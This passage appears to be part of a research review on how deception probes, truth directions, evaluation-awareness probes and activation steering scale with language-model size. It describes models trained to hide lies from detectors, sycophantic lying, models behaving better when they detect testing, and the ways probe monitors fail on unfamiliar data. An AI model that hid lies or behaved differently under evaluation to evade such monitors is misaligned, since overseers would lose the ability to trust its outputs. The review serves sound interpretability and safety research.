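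One study tested four Qwen2.5 chat models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and two DeepSeek variants, with 1.5 and 7 billion, that had extra training in step-by-step reasoning. Probes on the smallest models did no better than chance. Those on the 7- and 14-billion-parameter chat models reached 70 to 80% accuracy, and the probe on the larger reasoning variant exceeded 90%. That variant is the same size as the 7-billion-parameter chat model, so its advantage comes from training. Accuracy was near chance in the early layers and peaked about two-thirds of the way through the network. Wu and Wei's best layers for truth were at similar relative depths, 0.64 to 0.80.

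Larger models may represent more clearly that an argument is false. But they may also write false arguments that differ more from their honest ones, which would make deception easier for a probe to detect. Boxo and colleagues found some evidence of this. Their evaluation classified 66.5% of responses from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model as deceptive, compared with 79.2% from the 14-billion one. If these are shares of the arguments that were meant to deceive, and half of all the arguments were honest, even a perfect detector would match the labels only 83% of the time for the small model and 90% for the large one. Failed attempts at deception would therefore lower the probe's accuracy more on the small model, but not to chance. A simpler explanation is that the small model often didn't know which option was right. Arguing for either one would then be the same task, and its activations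 would contain no deception to detect.

Giving every model the same text separates reading from writing. Unlike Boxo and colleagues, two related studies of lie detectors did this, using pairs of truthful and deceptive responses written in advance. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), the detector's score rose from 0.981 on a model with 1 billion parameters to 0.989, 0.993 and 0.995 at 3, 8 and 70 billion. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) tested models up to 405 billion parameters and also reports that larger models yield stronger detectors. Together with Wu and Wei's results, this is good evidence that probes can recover more information about a text from larger models when the models only read it. It is weaker evidence about deception itself, because anyone who reads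 these conversations can spot the lie.

Probe error also depends on how the text was written. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a detector on text from other models, then applied it to responses that an 8-billion-parameter model had written itself. At its most sensitive settings, the detector flagged more than half of the truthful responses. The trend in *Caught in the Act* is probably due to both better representations and more distinguishable arguments, but how much each contributes is unknown.

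### Counting directions for deception

Boxo and colleagues also counted the directions that carry information about deception. They projected out one probe's direction after another until new probes did no better than chance. They found about 20 directions in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in both the 14-billion one and the larger DeepSeek variant. They suspect that more capable models have even more.

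But the number of rounds can be much higher than the number of separate representations. A probe fitted to limited data only approximates the right direction. If the cosine between the two is 0.5, projecting out the fitted direction leaves 87% of the right direction's length, and the next probe can find it again. This problem gets worse with width, because the same examples have to determine more weights, and the 14-billion-parameter model is 2.5 times as wide as the 3-billion one. Probes on larger models also start from a higher accuracy, so their accuracy has to drop further. The counts show that removing deception by repeated projection takes more rounds in the larger models, but not that those models represent deception in five times as many ways.

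### Chat models and unfamiliar data

Most deployed models have had further training as assistants, and the size law holds fairly well for such models. Wu and Wei fitted last-token probes to the chat versions of all seven Qwen2.5 models, using true and false statements and up to 100,000 labels. The exponent α was 0.30, compared with 0.27 for the base models, and error was 13 to 40% lower than in the base models at every size. The constants also differed, so formulas fitted to the base models overestimated the chat models' error in all 56 measurements, by an average of 0.084. How chat models behave on the other five tasks, or with the all-layer probe, is still unknown.

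The laws cover only mild differences between training and test data. For true and false statements, Wu and Wei tested probes on types of fact that were absent from training. A probe might be trained on birthplaces and tested on marriages, for example, but both kinds of statement are single sentences from similar templates. For jailbreaks and prompt injection, they held out pairs of requests but not the surrounding text, so the test gives little evidence of how probes would perform on a new style of jailbreak. They report no experiment that trained a probe on one of the six datasets and tested it on another.

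In *Cross Dataset Transfer Evaluation of Deception Probes*, probes tested on the same dataset they were trained on had an AUROC of 0.863 for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, 0.908 for one with 3 billion and 0.936 for one with 8 billion. But when the study's probes were tested on a different dataset, their average AUROC over 30 tests was 0.468, slightly worse than guessing. Improvement with model size on a probe's own dataset therefore doesn't show that the probe will work on other datasets.

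Probes can look less reliable on larger models when tested on unfamiliar data. Kumar (2026) tested deception probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. AUROC was above 0.96 on clean benchmarks but collapsed when the data changed, and the drop seemed to be greater for larger models. Adding examples in varied writing styles to the probes' training data restored near-perfect detection at both 4 and 27 billion parameters, so Kumar attributes the pattern to narrow training data rather than model size.

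Lies that a model has learned in training are even harder to detect. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested lie detectors on 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When a prompt led the models to lie, the lies of more generally capable models were easier to detect. The researchers then trained 13 versions of two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models to hide in their answers something they discussed openly in their written reasoning. Balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rates for lies and for honest answers, was 0.81 to 0.85 for prompted lies, but for trained lies it was 0.52 with one activation probe and 0.65 with the other, where 0.5 is chance. All 13 models are the same size, so it is unknown whether such lies are easier to detect in larger models.

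### False alarms

Because probe error doesn't depend on a threshold, Wu and Wei also measured the share of harmful or false examples that a probe misses when false alarms are limited to 1% or 0.1% of the other examples. Formulas of the same form fitted this miss rate about as well as the error. But these false-alarm rates are for the test examples themselves, while an operator has to choose a threshold on one set of inputs and use it on another.

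In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues set their probe's threshold to give false alarms on 1% of ordinary chat responses. At that threshold, the probe caught 95 to 99% of deceptive responses in other data.

Hollinsworth and colleagues found less encouraging results when they compared probes at thresholds that catch 90% of deceptive responses. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, a probe trained on the same dataset flagged 3 in every 1,000 honest responses, while probes trained on two other datasets flagged 37 and 140. On a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, switching datasets raised the number from 19 per 1,000 to between 430 and 670. These increases are far larger than the improvement Wu and Wei's law predicts from doubling a model's size. Hollinsworth and colleagues advise developers to prioritize the detector's training data over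 scale.

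## What a probe detects in a small model and in a large one

A probe that works on the dataset it was trained on but fails on another has probably learned a cue that correlates with the label only in the first. The cue can also differ between models. Probes on a small and a large model may both reach an AUROC of 0.95 even though one detects word choice and the other a more abstract property.

Sentences about cities show how this can happen. "The city of Paris is in France" is true and "The city of Paris is in Japan" is false, and only the first names a city and a country that belong together. On such sentences, a probe for truth and a probe for this association produce the same results. Adding "not" separates the two probes. "The city of Paris is not in France" is false, although Paris and France still belong together, so the association probe ranks negated sentences in the wrong order and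 its AUROC drops from 1 to 0.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found nearly the same pattern across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Probes trained on plain city sentences were nearly perfect on such sentences from layer 4 onwards, but between layers 4 and 10 their AUROC on negated sentences was close to 0. At layer 7, a direction that reverses on negated sentences explained about 38% of the truth-related variation in the activations, and a general direction that doesn't reverse explained about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about a third, and in later layers the general direction explained more than the other. This change doesn't show in the AUROC on plain sentences, which was nearly perfect at all these layers.

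### How to find out what a probe reads

A control experiment removes the property a probe is meant to detect and tests whether the probe still works. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights and fitted truth probes to its activations. AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model. The probes therefore depend on something the model learned in training. However, a model also learns to associate Paris with France in training, so this control can't show whether the probes detect truth or association.

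Another control trains a probe on a rival explanation instead of the property itself. True sentences are often more likely than false ones, so a truth probe might just measure how predictable a text is. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on text that made no factual claims and ended in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. These likelihood probes could judge translations of Spanish words, where truth and likelihood had a correlation of 0.95, but did worse than chance on some datasets where true statements tended to be less likely than false ones. Truth probes on larger models often did well on both kinds of data, so they must use more than likelihood.

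Transfer tests apply a probe to new data, and are most informative when that data breaks the link between the label and a particular cue, as negation does. A failed transfer doesn't mean the model lacks the information. One of Poulis and colleagues' tests used claims about how many cities in a list were in a given country. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, but a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82.

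In an intervention, researchers add the probe's direction to the model's activations and check whether its answers change. Marks and Tegmark did this with false statements such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'". On their scale, 0 means no change and 1 means the model called the false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the direction given by the difference between average activations on true and false city sentences scored 0.77, and the direction from likely and unlikely text scored 0.70. Truth and likelihood nearly coincide in the Spanish data, so the experiment shows that both directions affect the answer but not which property either one represents.

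### Truth directions from 7 to 70 billion parameters

Marks and Tegmark compared Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and argued that larger models represent more abstract properties. They plotted each model's activations along the two directions in which the activations varied most. For statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", the smallest model's activations clustered by surface features, such as the presence of the word "eighty". The 13-billion-parameter model's activations separated true statements from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than". A feature like "the first number is bigger" would produce this pattern, because it makes one kind of statement true and the other false. In the 70-billion-parameter model, true and false statements of both kinds separated along a common direction, as expected if that direction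 represents truth.

Transfer also improved with size. In the two larger models, probes trained on both kinds of number comparison correctly classified more than 95% of the statements about Spanish words. In the interventions, whether the truth direction had more influence in the larger model depended on the method used to find it. When Marks and Tegmark found the direction by logistic regression on city sentences, its effect on false statements rose from 0.13 in the 13-billion-parameter model to 0.55 in the 70-billion-parameter one. When they used the difference between averages, the effect fell from 0.77 to 0.58.

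The change from narrow to general directions also happens with depth inside a single model. In the early layers of the 13-billion model, the direction separating true from false city sentences was opposite for plain and negated sentences. Further on, the two directions were at right angles, and in later layers they lined up. A LessWrong post, *how well do truth probes generalise*, describes about 1,500 probes on the chat version of this model, which has 40 layers. Probes up to layer 9 transferred poorly. From layer 13 on, 36% of probes recovered more than 80% of the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the new dataset. A study that probes a small model at too early a layer may therefore miss an abstract direction that appears a few layers later.

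This could have affected the comparison by Bao and colleagues, who trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on negated ones. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low bar. The probes succeeded on no topics in Llama-2-7B and on four in Llama-2-13B. In the newer Llama 3.1 family, they succeeded on four topics at 8 billion parameters, five at 70 billion, and all six in the 70-billion chat model. But Bao and colleagues probed the 8-billion model around layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions still evenly mixed. Probing a later layer might have narrowed the difference between the 8-billion and 70-billion models. The results also suggest that training matters, since the 8-billion model from 2024 matched the 13-billion one from 2023.

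Probes seem to detect some kinds of lies hardly any better in a large model than in a small one. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026), probes on Llama-3.3-70B transferred well between five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethics. They mostly failed, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on sycophantic lies, in which the model drops its own answer to agree with a user who claims to be an expert. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model showed a similar pattern.

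Ying and colleagues then compared base models with chat models. Probes trained on other kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in both the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter base models. In the chat models, the AUROC was 0.59 at 8 billion parameters and 0.62 at 70 billion. Chat training lowered the AUROC by 0.12 to 0.15, while the roughly ninefold increase in size changed it by at most 0.03.

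A probe trained on all the kinds of truth and lies did well on each of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists alongside narrower ones, and that probes trained on a single kind of data fail to find it. However, the joint probe had been trained on every kind of data they tested it on, so it may have combined several cues. Steering also casts doubt on their conclusion, because adding the narrow directions made the model more confident in correct answers, whereas adding the general one made its performance slightly worse. The model may encode general truth without using it to answer questions.

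### Does evaluation awareness grow with size?

The same uncertainty about what a probe detects affects research on evaluation awareness, a model's internal signal that it is being tested. If a model behaves better in tests than in ordinary use, safety tests will overstate how safe it is, so it matters whether larger models detect tests more easily.

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, report a power law for evaluation awareness across 15 models from four families, with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. The models they name include five sizes of Gemma 3, two each of Phi-3 and Llama 3.1, and one GPT-OSS model. They built their probes from 203 questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?", each with a "yes" and a "no" answer. The probe direction at each layer was the average difference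 between the activations for testing and for deployment (ordinary use). To score a new prompt, they measured how far each token's activation lay along this direction and averaged over all the tokens. They tested the probes on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, some from tests and some from deployment.

For each model, Chaudhary and colleagues took the layer where AUROC was furthest from 0.5 in either direction. They therefore count an AUROC of 0.22 as stronger awareness than one of 0.75, even though a probe with an AUROC of 0.22 ranks most pairs of prompts the wrong way round. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026), which uses a similar probe and dataset, reports an AUROC in Phi-3-Medium of 0.73 at one layer and 0.22 at several others. Distance from 0.5 shows that the two groups of prompts differ along a direction,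 which is weaker evidence than a correct ranking. Chaudhary and colleagues also give no exponent for their power law, so readers can't use it to predict the value for a larger model.

Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, applied much the same method to 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5. Manek also asked each model directly whether each prompt came from a test or from deployment:

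| Model | Highest AUROC | Relative depth of best layer | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.711 | 0.33 | 0.560 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.791 | 0.96 | 0.492 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 0.792 | 0.97 | 0.475 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 0.690 | 0.56 | 0.590 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 0.754 | 0.02 | 0.615 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 0.730 | 0.03 | 0.588 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 0.756 | 0.89 | 0.770 |
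| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0.660 | 0.98 | 0.610 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 0.586 | 0.30 | 0.507 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.873 | 0.38 | 0.508 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.694 | 0.43 | 0.515 |

As model size increases, AUROC rises, falls and then partly recovers in Qwen 2.5, while in Gemma 2 it falls throughout. With 200 prompts of each kind, an AUROC near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.024, so Qwen's drop from 0.792 to 0.690 and Gemma's overall decline are too large to be sampling noise. Qwen's recovery to 0.730 could be noise.

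The two studies disagree more about how far the trend extends than about the data. Chaudhary and colleagues also found no increase with size in Qwen, but they excluded the family because other researchers had found signs that Qwen models had seen some benchmarks in training. Manek checked whether the models had seen the test prompts in training. None of them could complete a prompt from its first 60%, and all of them predicted these prompts less well than similar ones. In Gemma 3, Singh and Chaudhary's highest AUROC rises from 0.61 at 1 billion parameters to 0.75 at 4 billion and 0.79 at 12 billion. Awareness, as these probes measure it, therefore rises with size in Gemma 3, falls in Gemma 2 and neither rises nor falls in Qwen 2.5, so a single law for all families looks wrong.

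Probe error on true and false statements fell steadily as model size increased in the same Qwen 2.5 family, but those probes were trained on up to a million examples similar to the test data. The evaluation-awareness probes are trained on questions about being tested, then used to classify prompts that mostly don't mention it. In the published examples, each pair has the same question with different answers, so the direction may separate "yes" from "no" as much as testing from deployment.

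The last column of the table is another reason for caution. Probes on the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter Qwen models have the highest AUROC in that family, but the models themselves do no better than chance when asked. The probe on the smallest Llama model has the highest AUROC of all, and that model is also near chance, though it gave a usable answer to only 60% of the prompts.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a similar gap in six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. AUROC at the best layer was above 0.7 in every model, and a control with random directions confirmed that this separation was specific to the probe. Yet a prompt's probe score barely predicted whether the model would remark that it was being tested. The rank correlation stayed below 0.19, and in four of the six models random directions did at least as well. Adding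 the probe direction during generation still made such remarks more common in several models, most of all in Qwen3-8B.

### Why the best layer may move

Manek also finds that in Qwen 2.5, the best layer to probe moves from near the end of the network to near the beginning as the model grows. Its relative depth is 0.96 to 0.97 at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, but 0.02 to 0.03 at 14 and 32 billion. The shift is smaller in Gemma 2 and absent in the two Llama models. Chaudhary and colleagues had already found that the best layer was very early in some large models, at layer 2 in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and layer 3 in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model.

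Manek cautiously suggests that small models rely on local cues, which become linearly separable only after much processing, while large models represent testing in early layers as a general property of the prompt. This is hard to reconcile with how transformers work, because recognizing a property of a whole prompt requires combining information from many tokens, and little of that has happened by the first layers. Poulis and colleagues also found that truth directions become more general with depth, so one would expect to find surface cues in early layers.

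The exact position of the peak makes the surface explanation more likely. Qwen2.5-14B has 48 layers, so a relative depth of 0.021 is layer 1, and Manek takes activations before each layer's attention runs. If the numbering starts at 1, as Manek states, each of these activations depends only on its own token, and averaging the scores over a prompt amounts to a weighted word count. An AUROC of 0.754 would then mean that test prompts and deployment prompts use different words, which a simple text classifier could also detect. If the numbering starts at 0, one layer has already run, and the activations contain only a little context.

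Manek also takes the probe's direction from the answer token, "A" or "B", at the end of a multiple-choice question, but scores the probe by averaging over all the tokens of an ordinary prompt. Before any attention has run, the activations for "A" and "B" differ only because the letters do, so the direction can't contain anything about testing. Manek acknowledges that the mismatch between tokens means the sign of the score has no fixed meaning. The mismatch also makes the peak's location hard to interpret, because a layer can score well if the direction happens to line up with some difference in vocabulary.

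Within a single model, the layer where a probe works best can depend on which tokens it reads. On the 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model, Heidari and colleagues got an AUROC of about 0.8 at the last token in the earliest layers, and roughly chance in later layers. When they averaged over all tokens, the middle layers also separated the two groups. AUROC can also differ sharply between neighbouring layers. In Singh and Chaudhary's results for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, it was 0.79 at layer 16 and 0.46 at layer 17. A single layer adds only a little to the residual stream, so a drop this large suggests an unstable probe direction more than a sudden loss of information.

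Probes can respond to surface cues at later layers as well. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to separate benchmark questions from real users' requests, then had another model rewrite some of the requests in benchmark format, for example with four answer options. At layer 24, the probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten requests as tests. It also missed every prompt from a dialogue test, which looked like casual conversation. The results were nearly the same from layer 8 to the last layer, so a late peak doesn't prove that a probe has detected an abstract representation.

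When Devbunova trained a probe on both formats in both contexts, it flagged all the dialogue prompts but only 7.2% of the rewritten requests. The model therefore contains the information needed to separate the groups, though the probe may have learned to recognize that particular dialogue dataset. The original probe also may not have been wrong about the rewritten requests, since a person might well think a question with four answer options is a test.

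The models' written reasoning is better evidence that larger models use more context. Singh and Chaudhary asked six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters to explain whether each prompt came from a test, and used another model to sort the explanations. Explanations based on format or artificial-looking details made up 96% of the total for the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, 94% for the 4-billion model and 66% for the 12-billion model. Most of the 12-billion model's other explanations involved inferring the prompt's purpose or recognizing a known benchmark. The two Phi-3 models showed a similar shift.

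Written reasoning may not match what happens inside a model, and small models may be worse at explaining their answers. But a second method, which estimates how much each input token contributes to the answer, gives results consistent with the explanations. The top 5% of tokens supplied about 70% of the signal in the smaller Phi-3 model and 45% in the larger one. Larger models may well rely less on isolated cues, even if the early-layer probes on them do little more than count words.

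### Different kinds of deception at one size

Probes for the same concept can detect different properties even on a single model. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma 2 9B. Each probe learned from simple factual statements that followed an honest instruction or a dishonest one, such as "Pretend you are a deceptive person making statements about the world." They left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe would learn the intention to deceive instead of whether the statement was false.

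The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, while the choice of layer explained 2.7% and the choice of facts 2.5%. Natarajan and colleagues then wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, including evasion, concealment and lying under pressure. On a dataset where models are pressured to deny known facts, the standard probe had an AUROC of 0.374, so it tended to rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies. The probe for lying under pressure reached 0.697.

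One example suggests why. The model, playing a Boeing spokesperson, truthfully answered a question about whether the company had known of software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive, but a second linear probe for deception on the same model, trained on instructions to tell outright lies, did not. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the standard probe responds to a departure from the assigned role, while the second responds to whether the facts are right.

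Across ten datasets, average AUROC was 0.689 for the standard probe and 0.797 for the best of the 16 specialized probes on each dataset. The 0.797 is optimistic because the researchers used the test results to pick the best probes. A single probe chosen on separate examples averaged 0.721. To test specialization more fairly, the researchers generated new data for each type of deception. The matching probe beat the standard one on 12 of the 16 types but ranked among the top three on only eight. The types also overlap, since the scores of the 16 probes fell into four groups, one of which contained only the counterfeiting probe.

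Natarajan and colleagues repeated the analysis on Llama-3.3-70B, where the wording of the instructions explained 71.0% of the variation. The probes were no less dependent on how the researchers described deception, even though this model is almost eight times as large. The researchers did not repeat the comparison of specialized probes, so it is unknown whether the larger model groups the types of deception in the same way.

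## Average steering effect in small and large models

Probes make fewer errors on larger models, but published studies disagree about whether steering also works better on them. Researchers found larger models harder to steer in Llama 2, OLMo-2 and Gemma 3, whereas a study in *Science* of 512 concepts found them easier. When another team reran the *Science* study's benchmark, the smaller model was easier to steer with some methods of building the steering vector and harder with others. All these results are averages, which can hide inputs on which a vector has no effect or the opposite of the intended effect.

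### Why the choice of strength matters

Steering works only within a range of strengths. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) tested this on three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters, using 150 concepts and 50 prompts. As the strength α increased, the success rate rose and then fell, because fewer responses showed too little of the concept but more were spoiled by too much steering. The useful range depended on the concept, the prompt and the method. On two of the models, a vector taken from a probe needed an α about 20 times as large as a mean-difference vector for a similar effect.

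This makes it hard to compare two models fairly. Suppose that steering succeeds on these shares of prompts:

| Strength | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% |
| 2 | 30% | 60% |
| 4 | 60% | 20% |
| 8 | 40% | 0% |

The small model looks three times as steerable as the large one at a strength of 4, but the large model looks twice as steerable at a strength of 2. Each model reaches 60% at its own best strength. Averaged over the four strengths, the small model leads by 35% to 27.5%. It also has a wider usable range, reaching at least 30% at three strengths, compared with two for the large model.

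The studies of model size differ in which of these summaries they use. One reports the effect at a single strength, another averages over a fixed set of strengths, a third reports the best result from a list of strengths, and a fourth measures the width of the usable range. Their results could therefore differ even if they had all tested the same two models.

### Refusal in Llama 2

In *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025) applied CAA to the Llama 2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Each test question contained a request for help with something harmful, such as stealing money, and offered a refusal and a helpful reply as options A and B. The researchers rescaled the steering vector to the average length of the differences between paired activations. They added or subtracted the vector at every token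 in one layer and measured how much the probability of the refusal option changed. They repeated this for every layer but did not vary the steering strength.

In all three models, steering worked best at a relative depth of about 0.4, close to where Panickssery and colleagues had found the peak in the two smaller ones. The effect at the best layer shrank with size, and Ali and colleagues summarized the decline with a formula:

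y = 0.081 + 2.4·e^(−0.42x)

Here y is the peak effect and x is the number of parameters in billions. The formula gives 0.21 for the 7-billion-parameter model, 0.09 for the 13-billion one and 0.08 for the 70-billion one. Nearly all of the decline occurs between 7 and 13 billion parameters, and the effect falls by only 0.01 from 13 to 70 billion.

The formula has three constants and is fitted to only three models. An exponential curve of this kind can be drawn through any three steadily falling values, so the good fit is no evidence that the decline is exponential or that it levels off at 0.081. The formula also gives impossible values for smaller models, such as an effect of 1.12 at 2 billion parameters, since a probability can't change by more than 1. The data do show that at one strength, on one behaviour, steering moved the smallest of the three models the most.

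Ali and colleagues suspect that the steering vector has less effect in larger models because they do more computation after it is added. The layer counts don't fit this explanation very well. At a relative depth of 0.4, the 7-billion-parameter model has about 19 layers left, the 13-billion model 24 and the 70-billion model 48. The explanation would require the first 5 extra layers to cut the effect by more than half and the next 24 to make almost no difference.

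Another possible reason is that larger models give their most likely answer a higher probability. Suppose a vector adds 1 to the log-odds of refusing, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of refusing to the probability of not refusing. This raises a refusal probability of 0.80 to 0.92, a gain of 12 percentage points, but raises 0.95 to 0.98, a gain of 3. Subtracting the vector lowers the first probability by about 20 points and the second by about 8.

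This would also explain why subtracting the vector had a larger effect than adding it in all three Llama models. Ali and colleagues give a similar explanation, that safety training had already pushed the models close to maximum refusal, leaving more room to lower refusal than to raise it. If the larger models started closer to certainty, part of the trend with size comes from measuring in probabilities. Reporting the same results in log-odds would show how large that part is.

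### OLMo-2 with 7 and 32 billion parameters

To get examples of bad model output for training classifiers to detect it, Deshpande and colleagues steered two OLMo-2 models towards hallucination, sycophancy, toxicity and unfaithfulness, which here means giving answers that a supplied document doesn't support. For each concept, they built vectors from 128 pairs of examples using four methods: CAA, CAA with the vector scaled to length 1, the weights of a logistic-regression probe, and a recursive feature machine (RFM). The RFM trains a nonlinear classifier and finds the direction that most affects its output.

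They added the vectors to the last token at every layer, using the same ten strengths, from 0.1 to 1.0, for both models. Each model wrote up to 256 tokens in reply to each of 100 prompts. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how strongly each response showed the concept, a reward model rated its coherence, and they measured its diversity with a standard vocabulary metric.

The main comparison used the harmonic mean of the three scores, which falls sharply if any one score is low. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 have an ordinary mean of 0.67 but a harmonic mean of 0.42, lower than the harmonic mean of three scores of 0.6. The harmonic mean is suitable here because a strongly toxic response is of little use if it is gibberish. Results from classifiers trained on steered text from the 7-billion-parameter model support this choice. For sycophancy and unfaithfulness, the settings that showed the concept most strongly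 tended to produce worse classifiers.

The smaller model had the higher average on both success alone and the combined score. Its combined score was higher in 14 of the 16 combinations of concept and method, and significantly higher in eight of those. The larger model scored significantly higher in two combinations, and the other six showed no clear difference. The 16 results are not fully independent, because the four methods share the same concepts, examples and prompts. With about 1,000 responses per model in each setting, even a small difference can be statistically significant.

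Stronger steering made both models less coherent and their responses more alike. Deshpande and colleagues measured diversity across responses by how far a set of them could be compressed, since responses that repeat one another compress further. Diversity fell as strength increased in seven of the eight combinations of model and concept, with a correlation as strong as −0.93. It rose only for sycophancy in the 7-billion-parameter model. Diversity fell faster in the larger model, so including it in the combined score would have widened the smaller model's lead. Stronger steering also tended to shorten the smaller model's responses and lengthen the larger one's.

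The weak point is the shared set of strengths, because a strength that suits one vector can be far too high for another. On the 7-billion-parameter model, a strength of 0.7 was far too high for the ordinary CAA vector but quite suitable for the vector scaled to length 1, for the same concept. With the ordinary vector, a hallucination detector trained on the steered text had an AUROC of 0.99 at a strength of 0.4 and 0.65 at 0.7. With the scaled vector, the AUROC was 0.94 at 0.4 and 0.99 at 0.9.

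Changing the model could shift the useful range of strengths just as much. OLMo-2-32B has 64 layers and the 7-billion-parameter model has 32, so steering every layer at the same strength pushes the larger model twice as many times. Its activations may also differ in length, which would change the effect of a given strength. The comparison averages over all ten strengths, so the 32-billion-parameter model may have done worse only because more of them were unsuitable for it. Deshpande and colleagues limit their conclusion to OLMo and do not report how the models compare when each is steered at its own best strength.

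### False facts in Gemma 3

Testing a range of steering strengths on each model avoids this problem. The forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* describes a small experiment that did this on Gemma 3, which the author had Claude carry out. The aim was to make the models say that the caracara, a kind of falcon, is an owl. The steering vector was the difference between the activations for "owl" and "hawk" in a sentence about the caracara. At each strength, the author recorded how many answers contained the word "owl" and how many of five simple Python problems the model got wrong.

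The usable range lies between the steering strength at which the model starts to say "owl" and the strength at which it can no longer program. The smaller models had such a range, but the larger ones became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer, so no strength worked. On two more questions, one about Australia's capital and one about a planet, the range again narrowed with model size across the three smaller models.

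This is direct but thin evidence that larger models have a narrower range of usable steering strengths. Each vector came from a single pair of words, and a model's score on five programming problems can only change in steps of 20 points. One reader, who strongly recommended steering more layers, had tested a different method that steers through the model's weights. They tried it on Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 12 billion parameters and found no clear limit as size increased.

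Small models may also be easier to steer because their knowledge is weaker. A small model may have only a vague idea what a caracara is, and a vague belief is easier to overturn than a firm one. The author similarly suspects that larger models may recall facts through mechanisms that are stronger and spread over more layers, so that a simple vector can't override them. If so, the result is about contradicting what a model knows and may not apply to changing its tone or its willingness to refuse. The example of Australia's capital doesn't rule this out, because small models are likely to know the capital but may know it less firmly than large ones.

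In the comments, the author attributed the difficulty mostly to the task of producing one specific false fact, and partly to inexperience with steering. The difference between the models remained worrying, since all were tested on the same task.

### The 512-concept benchmark

The best-known opposing evidence comes from a study by Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, published in *Science* in February 2026. They steered open models, including Llama and DeepSeek, towards 512 concepts in five classes: fears, moods, personas, fields of expertise and places a person might love. Patringenaru (2026), in *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*, quotes their conclusion: "We observed that newer and larger LLMs were more steerable."

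In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) rerun the benchmark to test a new way of building the vectors. They keep the concepts, training data and scoring of the *Science* study. To find a vector for fear of marriage, for example, they give the model a few hundred statements such as "Life is what you make of it" and ask for its thoughts. Half the prompts begin with an instruction to play someone afraid of marriage. An RFM then finds a direction at each layer that separates the two halves, and the researchers add these directions at nearly every layer.

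The score for a concept depends on five questions, such as "What is the scariest thing in the world?" The steered model answers each question at several steering strengths, and GPT-4o judges whether each answer expresses the concept. Only the best answer to each question counts, so one strength that works is enough. The researchers chose a separate list of strengths for each model.

The original method used activations from the same token in every layer and gave an average score of 49.3% on Llama-3.1-8B. Davarmanesh and colleagues raised the score to 78.2% by choosing, at each layer, the token whose attention to the instruction was highest. They then replaced the yes-or-no labels for the concept with graded ones that increased with the token's attention to the instruction, which raised the score to 94.8%.

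The new labels had a different effect on the two models with 70 billion parameters:

| Labels | Statements used | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 400 | 78.2% | 83.0% | 74.7% |
| Graded | 400 | 94.8% | 72.5% | 83.0% |
| Yes or no | 1,200 | – | 83.4% | 72.1% |
| Graded | 1,200 | – | 84.3% | 85.9% |

With yes-or-no labels, the small model falls between the two large ones. With graded labels, it beats them by 12 and 22 points on the same amount of data, and it stays ahead even when they have three times as much. Steerability therefore appears to fall with size when all three models use graded labels, although it appears to rise steeply if the original 49.3% is compared with the scores in the last two columns.

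The claim about newer models does not hold consistently either. With 400 statements, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 scores 8 points lower than the older Llama 3.1 model of the same size when the labels are yes-or-no, and 10 points higher when they are graded.

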